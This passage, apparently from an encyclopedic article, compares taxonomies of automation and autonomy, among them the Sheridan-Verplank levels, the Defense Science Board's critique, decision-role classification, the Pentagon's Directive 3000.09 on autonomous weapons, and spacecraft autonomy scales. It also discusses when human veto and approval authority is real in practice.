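Endsley also listed other influences on how people cope with failure, including competing tasks, training and how clearly the display shows what the automation is doing. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) supports her on competing tasks, reporting that drivers who do something else at the wheel lose situation awareness under both kinds of automation, compared with manual driving. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) described earlier findings on partial automation as mixed, with some studies reporting poorly balanced workload and others reporting about the same workload as in manual driving.

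Endsley's list can explain why the lumberjack effect does not appear in some experiments, so those results do not necessarily disprove it. But the list also makes levels less useful for design. If a better display or a less busy operator can cancel the effect, a designer cannot predict the operator's performance from the level alone.

### The dispute over design

Kaber himself had questioned how useful levels are in an article that the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published with replies in 2018. EE World Online, an engineering news site, reports that the complaints he discussed included that designers should avoid some levels altogether, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they may address the wrong design question. Kaber was also concerned that experiments on levels gave inconsistent results and that the underlying models might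 not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He still wanted to keep levels. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he found them handy, thought designers had nothing better, and hoped finer levels would predict performance more accurately.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied to Kaber that researchers had been trying to make the framework work for 65 years, since Fitts's list, and that it was time to consider abandoning it. Finer levels would need even more data on human performance, and a critic had predicted as early as 1985 that nobody would ever collect enough. They also rejected the idea that critics must first supply a replacement, arguing that if the framework's predictions fail, the lack of an alternative does not make them correct.

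Some of their evidence came from people who had tried to use levels at work. A US Federal Aviation Administration working group reported in 2013 that several airlines had written rigid levels of automation into their policies and then dropped them. Pilots can engage the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in many combinations that do not fit on a single scale. The revised policies let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody said yes. The workshop response is weak evidence, but the airlines' experience is stronger because they had used levels in daily operations.

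Jamieson and Skraaning had also faced design questions that levels do not address. While planning a highly automated nuclear plant, they had to decide whether the crew should deal with many automated agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. Designs that differ in these ways could have the same level.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the framework, arguing that simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan, who had helped create the first scale, was less hopeful about prediction. According to EE World Online, he suspected that a science of dividing work between people and machines might be unachievable, and expected design to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".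 In another reply, John Lee suggested that looking at a system from several perspectives might work better than refining the single question of who does what. Lee's criticism also applies to decision-role classifications.

### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many studies of levels of autonomy that the Department of Defense had paid for. It concluded that the studies did not help designers much and advised the department to stop using levels.

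Designers have to decide whether the computer or the operator will perform each cognitive function, such as planning a route or recognizing a target. In the Board's view, levels draw attention to the computer and away from how it works with its operator. The armed services had made this worse by turning levels into development roadmaps, whose milestones were the computer functions needed for a given level. A program could reach every milestone and still leave gaps between what the machine did and what the mission required, which the services then had to fill with more people.

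Levels also imply that machine intelligence comes in discrete grades. People had read Sheridan's taxonomy as steps of increasing difficulty, in which engineers would build a level 4 machine on the way to level 5. The Board instead described autonomy as a continuum, from a human controlling every decision to a computer performing many functions under high-level supervision.

Finally, a vehicle's level can change during a mission and differ between functions, although numbered levels imply that a vehicle can operate at one level throughout. For example, a pilot may launch a drone by hand, and the drone then follows its own route while an analyst on the ground interprets the video. The flying then has a different level than it had at takeoff. It also has a different level from the interpretation of the video, just as different functions had different levels in the Hudson River landing.

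The Board added that levels encourage commanders to fear machines without limits, although people supervise every system to some degree.

The Board gives several examples of badly planned automation. Demand for drone surveillance had grown so much that a single combat air patrol often needed 170 people to support it. The Predator drone collected so much data that the services needed 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. The Board also estimated that automating takeoff and landing could save 30% of the Predator's operating costs. These figures make a good case for planning the work of people and machines together, but they are weaker evidence against levels because the Board does not show that a roadmap of levels caused any of these problems.

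### Three views in place of a number

As a replacement, the Board proposed that designers look at each system from three views, which it illustrated with an example about small drones. Two soldiers often flew a drone together, one steering and the other watching raw video. According to the Board, existing software could let one part-time operator manage several drones by naming a kind of object and an area to search, then waiting for an alert.

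The *cognitive echelon view* describes whose work the automation changes. The pilot and the sensor operator are at the lowest echelon, and they would no longer have to steer or watch a screen. Above them, a section leader plans the mission and coordinates vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the wider situation. Automating the pilot's job may give the section leader more to coordinate, which a rating of the drone alone would not show.

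The *timeline view* divides the mission into initiation, implementation and termination. Software might plan the search before takeoff, detect during the flight that the plan no longer fits, and fly the drone back at the end. The Board observed that developers had mostly automated the normal middle part of missions, such as flying a planned route, and had missed opportunities to automate the start, the end and changes of plan.

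The *trade-space view* asks what the whole system might lose in exchange for what the automation gains.

| Designers have to balance | Possible gain | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal results and resilience | More precision in familiar situations | Breakdowns when something unexpected happens |
| Efficiency and thoroughness | Less computation | Sticking to a plan that no longer fits |
| Central and distributed control | Decisions at the right echelon | Expensive coordination |
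| Local and global views | The right detail for the area | Too much data and slower decisions |
| Short-term and long-term goals | Trust, because risks match priorities | Poor collaboration |

In the drone example, software that searches for trucks by their usual shape may do very well until somebody covers a truck with branches. The unit would save time on ordinary searches but might miss the truck it most needed to find.

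The framework makes designers answer questions they could skip when assigning a level. It does not sort systems into categories, however, so raters have no label to agree on, buyers can't easily compare two drones, and legislators would struggle to write a rule with it. The Board did not test whether designers who use the three views build better systems, and it called the framework a candidate and a starting point for further work.

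*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), by Jeffrey Bradshaw, David Woods and two colleagues, includes among its myths that autonomy has only one dimension and that levels provide a useful scientific grounding for roadmaps. Woods is also listed as a panel member in the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (2012). The 2013 paper distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. One delivery robot might be able to cross a road well but have to wait for permission, while another has permission but crosses badly. A single scale has to rank one robot above the other, although only the second is likely to cause an accident.

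### Scales and roadmaps

Bradshaw and colleagues' objection about dimensions and the airlines' complaint about independent features apply to every scale meant to sum up a whole system in one number. The Board's point about a continuum also applies to every scale, but it is a weaker objection because all classifications draw lines, and some of these lines are sharp in practice. For example, an operator either has to approve an action or does not.

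The objection about whole missions rules out giving a drone a single level, but not giving a level to one function at one moment. The Board itself described Sheridan's taxonomy as a vocabulary for the state of the interaction at any given time during a mission. Used that way, a scale can record that a drone's steering changed from manual to automatic after takeoff.

The other two complaints are mainly about roadmaps. Sheridan and Verplank's levels do not measure intelligence, and most of them state what the human does as well as what the computer does. In a roadmap, only the computer's part of each description remains, and the highest level becomes the goal. Banning the word "level" would not solve this, because a military service could still pay contractors for each new computer function without asking what the operators would do, and end up with the same gaps and the same 170 people.

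The weak evidence on human performance is a problem for anyone who uses levels to choose a design. It matters less to operators who only want to know their job. At level 6 on the Sheridan-Verplank scale, for example, their job is to step in if they object, regardless of how well people do this in experiments.

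## Classification by decision role

A decision-role classification lets operators identify their own job without interpreting a numbered level. It applies six questions to one decision at a time.

- Who proposes the options?
- Who selects one of them?
- Who has to approve the selection before anything happens?
- Who executes it?
- Who can veto it?
- Who learns of it, and when?

The first five questions are about decision rights. People need to know about an action to correct it or answer for it, even though knowing about it doesn't give them a say in it.

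Suppose a hospital program proposes three drugs for a patient. A physician selects one, a pharmacist has to approve the order, a machine dispenses the pills, and a nurse who notices a problem can refuse to hand them over. Most numbered scales have only two parties, a human and a computer, and would assign selection, approval and veto to the human. Here three different people hold those roles, and each might skip a check because they believe one of the others has made it. Military crews divide decisions too. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the crew for a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone at three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

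### The upper levels of the 1978 scale as roles

At levels 5 to 10 of the Sheridan-Verplank scale, the computer proposes, selects and executes. The levels differ in the remaining roles and in who decides whether to do the job.

| Level | Who must approve | Who can veto | When the human learns of the action | Who decides to do the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Human | Human, by refusing approval | Beforehand | Human |
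| 6 | Nobody | Human, until time runs out | Beforehand | Human |
| 7 | Nobody | Nobody | Afterwards, always | Human |
| 8 | Nobody | Nobody | Afterwards, on request | Human |
| 9 | Nobody | Nobody | Afterwards, if the computer sees fit | Human |
| 10 | Nobody | Nobody | Afterwards, if the computer sees fit | Computer |

Levels 5 to 9 are five ways of assigning the roles in one decision, so a numbered scale can express a role classification as long as it covers a single decision. Level 10 differs from level 9 only in that the computer also decides whether to do the job. The scale has no single level for a maintenance robot that decides by itself to tighten a loose bolt but needs approval for the tool. It would be at level 10 for starting the job and at level 5 for choosing the tool.

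The scale leaves out many arrangements. If the human, the machine, both or neither can fill each of the six roles, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible assignments for one decision. Most are absurd, such as those in which nobody executes the action, but some that the scale omits are common. For example, nurses may propose shifts and let software select the roster, or a customer may decide to make a payment that the bank's fraud software can veto.

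### In, on and out of the loop

People often shorten a list of roles to "in the loop" (level 5, where the human approves), "on the loop" (level 6, where the human can veto) and "out of the loop" (levels 7 to 10). "Out of the loop" covers both a person who always gets a report afterwards and one who is never told anything.

A phrase such as "human in the loop" may fit one of a machine's decisions but not the whole machine. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) divides a weapon into at least four functions: mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, and sometimes navigates by itself, but does not choose its target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, according to the paper, is autonomous only in targeting, for which it uses motion detectors. Both weapons have a human in the loop, but for different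 decisions, and the phrase alone does not specify which.

### Target selection in Directive 3000.09

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons. It avoids this vagueness by classifying weapons according to who selects the target.

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation |
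|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Depends on the weapon |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Intervene and end the attack |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Possibly nothing |

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition includes operator-supervised weapons, so the Pentagon may call a weapon autonomous even if someone watches it the whole time. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 edition dropped the word "human" before "operator". The change made little difference, because the Pentagon defines an operator as a person.

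The directive may not keep this wording for long. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days, which NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives as early September, and CSIS reports that he also ordered yearly reviews. In August, the official list, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, still dated the directive January 25, 2023. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.)

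Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised weapons with a human on the loop. The match is loose because a "fire and forget" missile can be semi-autonomous if a person selected its target, even if nobody can call it back after launch. The person is then in the loop only for selecting the target. The Pentagon relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that, when the missile's seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are the ones the operator selected.

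The meaning of "selecting" is less clear. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to an operator and time the shot, provided that the operator keeps control over which targets to attack. An operator who only approves the machine's candidate therefore seems to count as having selected it. Just Security's example is the Altius, a drone made by the defense company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that the Altius may be an autonomous weapon that its users run as a semi-autonomous one. In terms of the six questions, the drone selects the target and the operator approves it.

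The directive also defines autonomous weapons by capability but semi-autonomous weapons by intended use. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select its targets, while a semi-autonomous one is *intended* to attack only targets an operator has selected. A drone with an unused ability to choose targets could meet both definitions. The department decides which weapons need extra review based on intended use, and exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode intended for autonomous use.

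In practice, the categories mainly determine which weapons must go through the review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that are very fast or come in overwhelming numbers, or if they protect deployed uncrewed vehicles. Under this exemption, they may target only equipment, not people. In the 2012 edition, the Department of Defense called such weapons "human-supervised" and also barred them from selecting people as targets under the exemption.

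Whatever a weapon's category, its commanders and operators must also be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define "appropriate", and Just Security reports that US diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgment depends on the setting. The categories therefore specify who selects the target, but not how carefully anyone must consider the decision.

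### Decision-makers and contributors

Most classifications start from a human who holds all the decision rights and ask how many of them a machine has taken over. Doshi and Moore (2025), in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, allow either side to be in charge. They describe tasks that one person and one generative AI system do together, and they do so along eight dimensions:

- how well defined the task is
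- whether the AI replaces or complements the person's effort
- whether the work is digital or physical
- how much checking the work needs
- how well defined the output is
- who has the authority to decide
- how standardized the AI system is
- what kind of person is using it

"Tensor" is a mathematical term that they borrow for a structure with many dimensions, and using theirs involves no calculation.

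In classifying the authority to decide, Doshi and Moore call one side the decision-maker and the other the contributor. The contributor's role has ten levels, from largest to smallest. At the first three, it offers many options, a few or one. At the fourth it can only approve the decision, and at the fifth it can only veto it. At the next three, it is only informed of the decision, either always, on request or when the decision-maker sees fit. At the ninth it is not informed, and at the tenth it has no part at all. Since either the person or the AI can be the decision-maker, there are 20 types. The bank's fraud software is a contributor with a veto over a human decision-maker, and the nurses who propose shifts are contributors to a decision that software makes.

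Two call center studies that Doshi and Moore use as examples show how much the roles can differ within one line of work. In one, an AI voice agent phoned people to find out whether they were interested in a financial product. Nobody intervened in the calls, and the human staff took over the resulting leads without verifying them. In the other, AI suggested replies to human agents, who decided whether to use them. A manager told only that both call centers "use AI" would not know whose mistakes to look for.

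Doshi and Moore count an AI system as the decision-maker if it picks an option, even when a person must approve it. The Pentagon would call a weapon with the same arrangement semi-autonomous because, in its view, the operator retains the decision. The two classifications differ only in whether they treat the machine or the person as "deciding", not in what each does. The six questions avoid this dispute by recording selection and approval separately.

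### What roles make clear

People can learn what they need to do from a list of roles. The Pentagon requires that the controls of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by clearly indicating which actions the operators need to perform and which the system will perform. In practice, a display that does this is classifying actions by decision role. If the display showed only "level 6", operators would need a manual to find out which actions were theirs.

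Classification by decision role also lets a system's role differ from one decision to the next, without averaging the roles into a single level. If a sentry gun selects a target and a person fires, a table can list the two decisions separately. People can then compare two weapons on the decision they care about, although they may still find that neither weapon is more autonomous overall.

Role descriptions also transfer between taxonomies more easily than numbers do. *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) defines five levels of automation almost entirely by role. The same role arrangements appear in three taxonomies under different numbers.

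| What the human does | Sheridan and Verplank | Doshi and Moore, AI as decision-maker | Simmler and Frischknecht |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Can veto it | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Always hears of it | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Hears of it on request | 8 | 7 | No such level |
| Hears of it if the machine sees fit | 9 | 8 | No such level |
| Never hears of it | No such level | 9 | 5 |

"A person approves each action" means the same in all three, whatever its number.

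Decision roles also help assign responsibility. Simmler, a legal scholar, and Frischknecht, who works on public management, set the boundaries between their levels by considering where people would change their view of who is responsible. They separate a machine that reports its actions from one that does not, even though the human stops neither, because people judge a human who knew what the machine was doing differently from one who didn't. They argue that human control decreases as the machine takes over more, so its users should take more precautions or may face liability. If a physician approved a harmful drug order from a diagnostic program, an investigator would ask what the physician knew, but if the program orders drugs without approval, it is better to ask who allowed it to do so.

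This is a reason to collect the facts about roles, but it does not yet provide a rule for assigning blame. Simmler and Frischknecht leave the question of how the levels affect legal responsibility and punishment to future research.

### Long tables and moving roles

A role classification quickly becomes long. If a delivery robot makes 25 kinds of decisions on a trip, the six questions produce 150 answers, which are too many to remember or use in an advertisement. Designers can shorten the table by grouping decisions with the same roles and listing only those that could hurt someone or cost a lot. The Pentagon has gone much further by basing its categories on a single decision.

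A short table of decision roles can miss the important decision if another system makes it. According to CSIS, the software that coordinates drones can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to strike, and it will soon do this without a human in the loop. People usually apply the Pentagon's categories to the drone or the munition. Someone who looks only at a drone that attacks the targets it receives might classify it as a semi-autonomous weapon. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any agent that can select and engage targets, including software. The existing wording already suggests this reading, since an operator has to be a person and targeting software is not one. But officials will notice the problem only if they ask who or what selected the target, rather than just whether the drone did.

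Roles also change during a task, sometimes without anyone deciding to change them. A Just Security article describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander selected the formation as the target, as the Pentagon allows for a semi-autonomous weapon. If the swarm now hunts for the tanks one by one, it is choosing targets itself and might mistake another tank for one from the formation. The article doubts that the original selection still covers these attacks, and finds it unclear whether the commander would be responsible if the attacks broke the laws of war.

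Letting approvals expire would partly solve this problem. The Pentagon requires its weapons to finish an attack within a period and an area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't must stop or request more input from an operator. This rule would keep the swarm from searching the next valley the following day, but the scattered tanks might still be inside the permitted area and period. The commander would also have to specify what ends the approval, such as the tanks breaking formation. In a role table, that condition belongs next to the name of the person who approves.

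### Authority that exists only on paper

The six questions record nominal authority, which is what the rules and controls allow a person to do. Effective authority is what the person can actually do to change the outcome. Two invented cases, one with a veto and one with approvals, show how nominal and effective authority can differ.

Software at a power company protects the grid by cutting off districts when demand is too high. It announces each cut and makes it 10 seconds later unless a supervisor vetoes it. The supervisor needs 15 seconds to judge whether a cut is necessary. For a veto to work as intended, the times have to satisfy

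time to notice + time to judge + time to press the button ≤ veto window

and here the judging alone takes longer than the window. If the supervisor waits until the judgment is complete, every cut goes ahead. If the supervisor vetoes every cut just in case, the grid loses its protection. Simmler and Frischknecht say that when a human has a veto, the machine's decisions still require human consent. In this control room, silence after 10 seconds means only that the supervisor is still thinking.

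The average can hide a worse problem. If obvious cases take 5 seconds and difficult ones 25, the veto works for the obvious cases but fails for the difficult ones, where the company most needs a second opinion. A supervisor who concludes after 15 seconds that the software is malfunctioning can't prevent the first cut, but may still be able to switch the software off before it cuts off more districts. A table should therefore list the right to veto one action separately from the right to stop the whole system.

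The company could make the veto effective by extending the window to 20 seconds, if the supervisor notices and presses quickly. It could also add a "hold" button, so that within 10 seconds the supervisor only has to recognize that a case needs thought. Or it could require approval, so that nothing is cut if the supervisor runs out of time. Each of these delays action, and some actions, such as defense against incoming missiles, can't wait. The Pentagon exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review for this kind of task, but it defines them as weapons designed so that operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon that gives its operators too little time to do that does not seem to fit the definition, and so should not get the exemption.

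The other case is an online shop whose software proposes refunds. An employee has to approve each one, and 120 requests arrive every hour, which leaves

3,600 seconds ÷ 120 requests = 30 seconds per request

with no breaks. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the employee needs 40 minutes of each hour and the approval is real. If it takes two minutes, the employee can check 30 requests an hour properly. The other 90 can wait, in which case 720 of them will have piled up by the end of an eight-hour shift, or the employee can approve them unread. The shop would then have a human in the loop for every refund and human judgment in a quarter of them.

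If the supervisor has no time to veto actions, they go through immediately, whereas if the employee has no time to approve them, they are at first only delayed. Once customers complain about the delay, the employee has a reason to start approving actions without reviewing them. The US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons described a similar situation in a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote. It said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes that the weapon recommends exercises little if any judgment, even with control over every part of the weapon. The delegation added that people can also put their judgment into effect through automation.

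Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator's ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. The Pentagon seeks indirect control by designing and testing weapons before anyone uses them. The shop could similarly test a rule that lets the software pay small refunds without an employee's approval. If the rule covers 100 of the 120 requests, the employee has three minutes for each of the other 20, enough for a two-minute check. The employee would then exercise more judgment while approving fewer requests. The shop should record that nobody approves small refunds individually and that a manager approved the rule.

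A taxonomy could count a role only if the person has enough time and information to perform it. A Pentagon directive adopts part of this approach. It requires controls to give operators clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and it requires the military services to certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment. It does not set a minimum decision time, which would be hard to choose for weapons as different as missile defense systems and slow underwater drones. People also need to be able to refuse without being punished, or they will approve whatever the system proposes.

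This stricter standard makes it harder for raters to agree. Anyone can check whether a control room has a veto button, but whether 10 seconds is enough depends on the supervisor, the case and the time of night. Instead of using a single label, the company can record both facts, for instance "supervisor can veto; 10 seconds available, 15 needed". The shop can measure how well its approvals work by slipping in 50 refund requests it knows are wrong. If the employee rejects only two, the approval step does very little, regardless of its classification in the table.

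Recording the times also affects who gets the blame. After an unnecessary power cut, an investigator who reads only "supervisor can veto" will probably first ask why the supervisor did nothing. If the table also lists who set the length of the veto window, the investigator can ask that person why it was 10 seconds.

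## Autonomy, machine complexity and task difficulty

The six questions about decision roles do not cover how sophisticated the machine is, and a spring and a neural network can fill the same role. People still tend to call a machine autonomous when it seems clever or copes with a hard job. The first habit confuses autonomy with implementation complexity, which is how sophisticated the machine's hardware and software are and how hard they are to build. The second confuses it with task and environment difficulty, which is how demanding the mission and its surroundings are, regardless of who or what carries it out. The case for leaving implementation complexity out of autonomy is strong. Leaving out difficulty is more controversial, and several well-known scales include it.

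### The same decisions, built simply or elaborately

Autonomy concerns who makes which decisions, and engineers can implement the same division of decisions in a simple machine or a complex one. One therefore can't infer a machine's autonomy from its complexity, or vice versa.

Suppose a hospital has a program that reads scans and lab results and advises a physician on which test to order next. The hospital changes one setting, and the program now orders the tests itself. Its code is as complicated as before, but the program now makes a decision that the physician used to make. Suppose also that an airport replaces the relays that run its driverless shuttle with a modern computer that does the same job. The controls are now much more complex, but the shuttle makes no new decisions.

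If complexity and autonomy always went together, two of the four cells in this table would be empty.

| | Simple machine | Complex machine |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | Radio-controlled toy car | Diagnostic program that advises a physician |
| The machine decides | Airport shuttle on a fixed track | Robotaxi in city traffic |

An airport shuttle is simple only compared with a robotaxi. The table is also compatible with a correlation between autonomy and complexity. A machine with no human to step in must handle unexpected situations itself, so more autonomous machines may well tend to be more complex. The shuttle is an exception because its designers used walls and barriers to prevent most of those situations.

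SAE International similarly uses airport shuttles to show that its driving levels don't rank systems by technical difficulty. Driverless shuttles have run on enclosed courses for decades, and they count as Level 4. The course is fixed, barriers keep everything else off it, and weather hardly matters. A Level 3 feature ranks lower because it needs a person to take over when it can't continue, but SAE considers one that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, significantly harder to build.

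SAE treats the machine's role and the conditions in which it performs that role as two axes, but acknowledges that its levels combine them into one for simplicity. An accurate description of a Level 1 to Level 4 feature therefore needs both the level and the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the feature is designed to work. A narrow ODD doesn't prove that the technology is limited, since a manufacturer may restrict a feature for business reasons, such as expected revenue.

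### Complexity, risk and maturity

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, argue that people use "autonomy" for at least three things: the relationship between human and machine, the machine's complexity, and the type of decision it makes. They suggest describing all three rather than searching for a unified set of levels.

Scharre and Horowitz's thermostat examples differ mainly in complexity. People tend to call a mechanical thermostat "automatic", a programmable one "automated" and one that learns its owner's habits "autonomous". All three control the heating without needing a person's approval, so the different words reflect how the devices work. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the words have no clear boundaries and that people will disagree about which one fits.

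A mine and a toaster differ in the type of decision they automate, which is when to explode for the mine and when to stop heating bread for the toaster. Both work by simple mechanical switches, and both leave the human out of the loop once activated, so the human's role and the machine's complexity alone are not enough to distinguish them.

Scharre and Horowitz describe the three dimensions as independent spectrums, but "spectrum" suits the first two better than the third. Selecting a target and timing a detonation are different decisions, and they have no order unless someone ranks them by a property such as risk. A decision-role table avoids this problem by naming each decision. SIPRI's *Mapping development autonomy in weapon systems* also calls autonomy three-dimensional.

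Autonomy is also different from maturity. Organizations that fund or buy technology often use technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (least mature) to 9 (most mature). In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) adapted these for autonomous space systems, with one scale for readiness and another for trust. They distinguish readiness levels, which describe technical maturity, from autonomy levels, which usually describe the roles of human and machine. The work came from a partnership of the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites.

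A prototype satellite that makes its own plans but has only run in a laboratory would have high autonomy and low readiness, while one that has operated reliably for 20 years on commands from the ground would have low autonomy and high readiness. If the prototype passes its tests and flies, its readiness rises but its autonomy stays the same. A buyer who knows only that a product has "Level 5" autonomy would therefore still need to ask whether it has been used in practice.

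### Levels for spacecraft

In *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, Baker and Phillips (2025) proposed six autonomy levels for satellites, modeled on those for cars and aircraft. They wanted a way to explain satellite autonomy to lawmakers, officials and the public.

| Level | What the spacecraft does | What people on the ground do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switches to a safe mode when something goes wrong | Analyze the situation and command all other actions |
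| 1 | Also reports on its own condition and surroundings | Check the reports and command the spacecraft |
| 2 | Also forecasts risks and plans responses | Decide whether to start a response |
| 3 | Carries out its own responses to faults and risks, and proposes mission plans | Approve mission plans |
| 4 | Plans and carries out mission actions, then reports them | Review its decisions on a regular schedule |
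| 5 | Also sets the parameters of the mission, and reports on request | Check occasionally |

Baker and Phillips deliberately left complexity out. They note that it could refer to the system, the environment or the task, and suggest that all three might rise with autonomy. They also think that components much simpler than AI can perform many autonomy functions.

Even so, some of the lower levels depend on how much the software can work out. A level 0 satellite already makes one decision alone, which is to enter safe mode, and its software may need only to check whether a reading is out of bounds. Level 2 software is much more sophisticated, since it forecasts risks and devises plans, but it has to wait for the ground to start any of them. The satellite gains substantial new authority only at level 3. A satellite that repaired its own faults by following a short list of fixed rules would have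 no clear place on the scale, because it would have some of the authority of level 3 without the forecasting and planning of level 2.

In a companion paper, *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), the same two engineers wrote a matching set of levels for ground stations. If software on the ground planned a mission and sent every command without a human operator, the satellite could be at level 0 and the ground station at level 4. Rating only the satellite would leave out the ground station's autonomy, just as rating only a drone leaves out the autonomy of other software that gives it targets. The paper suggests that the ground may be the best place to start adding autonomy, because engineers can test and adjust software there faster than in orbit.

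### The washing machine objection

Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), say that working without people isn't enough to give a washing machine a high autonomy level. Once somebody has pressed the start button, the machine needs no help until the end of the cycle, so a scale that measures only independence from people would rate it very highly during that time.

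Part of the objection holds even if autonomy concerns only who decides. A washing machine on a fixed cycle makes hardly any decisions, so it can't make many without people. But this point concerns how many choices the machine has, and a task with many choices can still be easy. Those who want difficulty to count need a further argument, usually that independence matters little if the task is easy.

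Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues (2018), in *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design*, put this view into a formula. They consider a washing machine, a robot vacuum and a self-driving car all quite independent, but call the washing machine merely automatic because its task is so simple. Their measure of autonomy, α, is

α = I × (1 − e^(−C/λ))

where I is the machine's independence, from 0 to 1. To find it, they add up the interactions in the task and calculate the share that the machine starts. C is the complexity of the task, which they relate to the number of ways of doing it and the uncertainty involved. The benchmark λ stands for the most complex task that current technology can manage. If either I or C is zero, so is the machine's autonomy.

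They try the formula on a capsule coffee machine, weighting each interaction by its duration in seconds and setting λ to 1.

| Version of the machine | Independence | Complexity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user supplies the capsule and cup and chooses the strength | 72% | 0.5 | 28.3% |
| The machine fetches capsules and cups itself | 98.2% | 0.5 | 38.6% |
| The machine chooses the coffee to suit the user | 72% | 1 | 45.5% |
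| The machine does both | 98.2% | 1 | 62.1% |

The independence figures come from timings, but Beernaert and colleagues acknowledge that the complexity figures, which heavily affect the results, are subjective. Choosing the coffee appears to add more autonomy than fetching the cups, but if the more complex task scored 0.75 instead of 1, choosing would yield 38.0%, slightly less than fetching.

A different problem is that the benchmark, λ, rises as technology advances, which lowers a machine's autonomy even if it works exactly as before and needs as much help. For example, a machine with an independence of 0.5 and a task complexity of 2.5 has an autonomy of 0.46 when λ is 1, but 0.36 when λ is 2. Beernaert and colleagues accept this, and think the first washing machine to run by itself was more autonomous in its day than the same machine would be now. This may suit a historian of technology,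 but for an owner it is odd that a machine can lose autonomy because of an invention elsewhere.

A writer at eVTOL News, a website about electric aircraft, by contrast rejects task complexity as a criterion. On this view, a machine is autonomous if nobody supervises it, and supervision means being both able and willing to intervene. Someone watching a vehicle on Mars, which is too far away to steer in real time, is only an observer, so the operation is autonomous. The writer calls this criterion objective. It does avoid scoring difficulty, but an inspector can check whether someone is able to intervene much more easily than whether they are willing to. The label also depends on the user's attention, so a washing machine would become autonomous whenever its owner stopped being ready to intervene.

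### Clough's levels for unmanned aircraft

*Metrics, Schmetrics!*, a 2002 paper by Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, presents a scale of 11 autonomous control levels for unmanned aircraft, numbered 0 to 10. Clough distinguished autonomy from intelligence. Beernaert and colleagues report that he considered a bacterium more autonomous than a toddler, even though the toddler is far more intelligent.

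However, Clough's levels include mission difficulty. According to Baker and Phillips, the lower levels describe a single aircraft and the upper levels describe groups. Clough first defined each level by what the aircraft perceives, how it analyzes and decides, and how it communicates and cooperates. In his final version, he used the four steps of a military decision cycle: observe, orient, decide and act.

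A drone that patrols alone, handles every fault and never needs an operator can't reach the upper half of the scale, because it has no other drones to cooperate with. It ranks below a group that coordinates well, even if that group needs its operators more often. The scale suits an air force that wants to measure its progress toward coordinated fleets, but it is less useful for deciding how many operators to hire.

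In their companion paper, Baker and Phillips object that putting single aircraft and groups on one scale implies that each member of a group must first reach level 4 or 5 by itself. A cluster of satellites might include one that only relays messages, an important job that needs little autonomy. They prefer to rate groups separately, and find that their six levels for a single satellite also work for a cluster without rewording.

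### Goals multiplied by uncertainties

Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), defines an autonomous system as one that can achieve a set of goals under a set of uncertainties, by itself, without outside intervention. His level of autonomy, L, is the product

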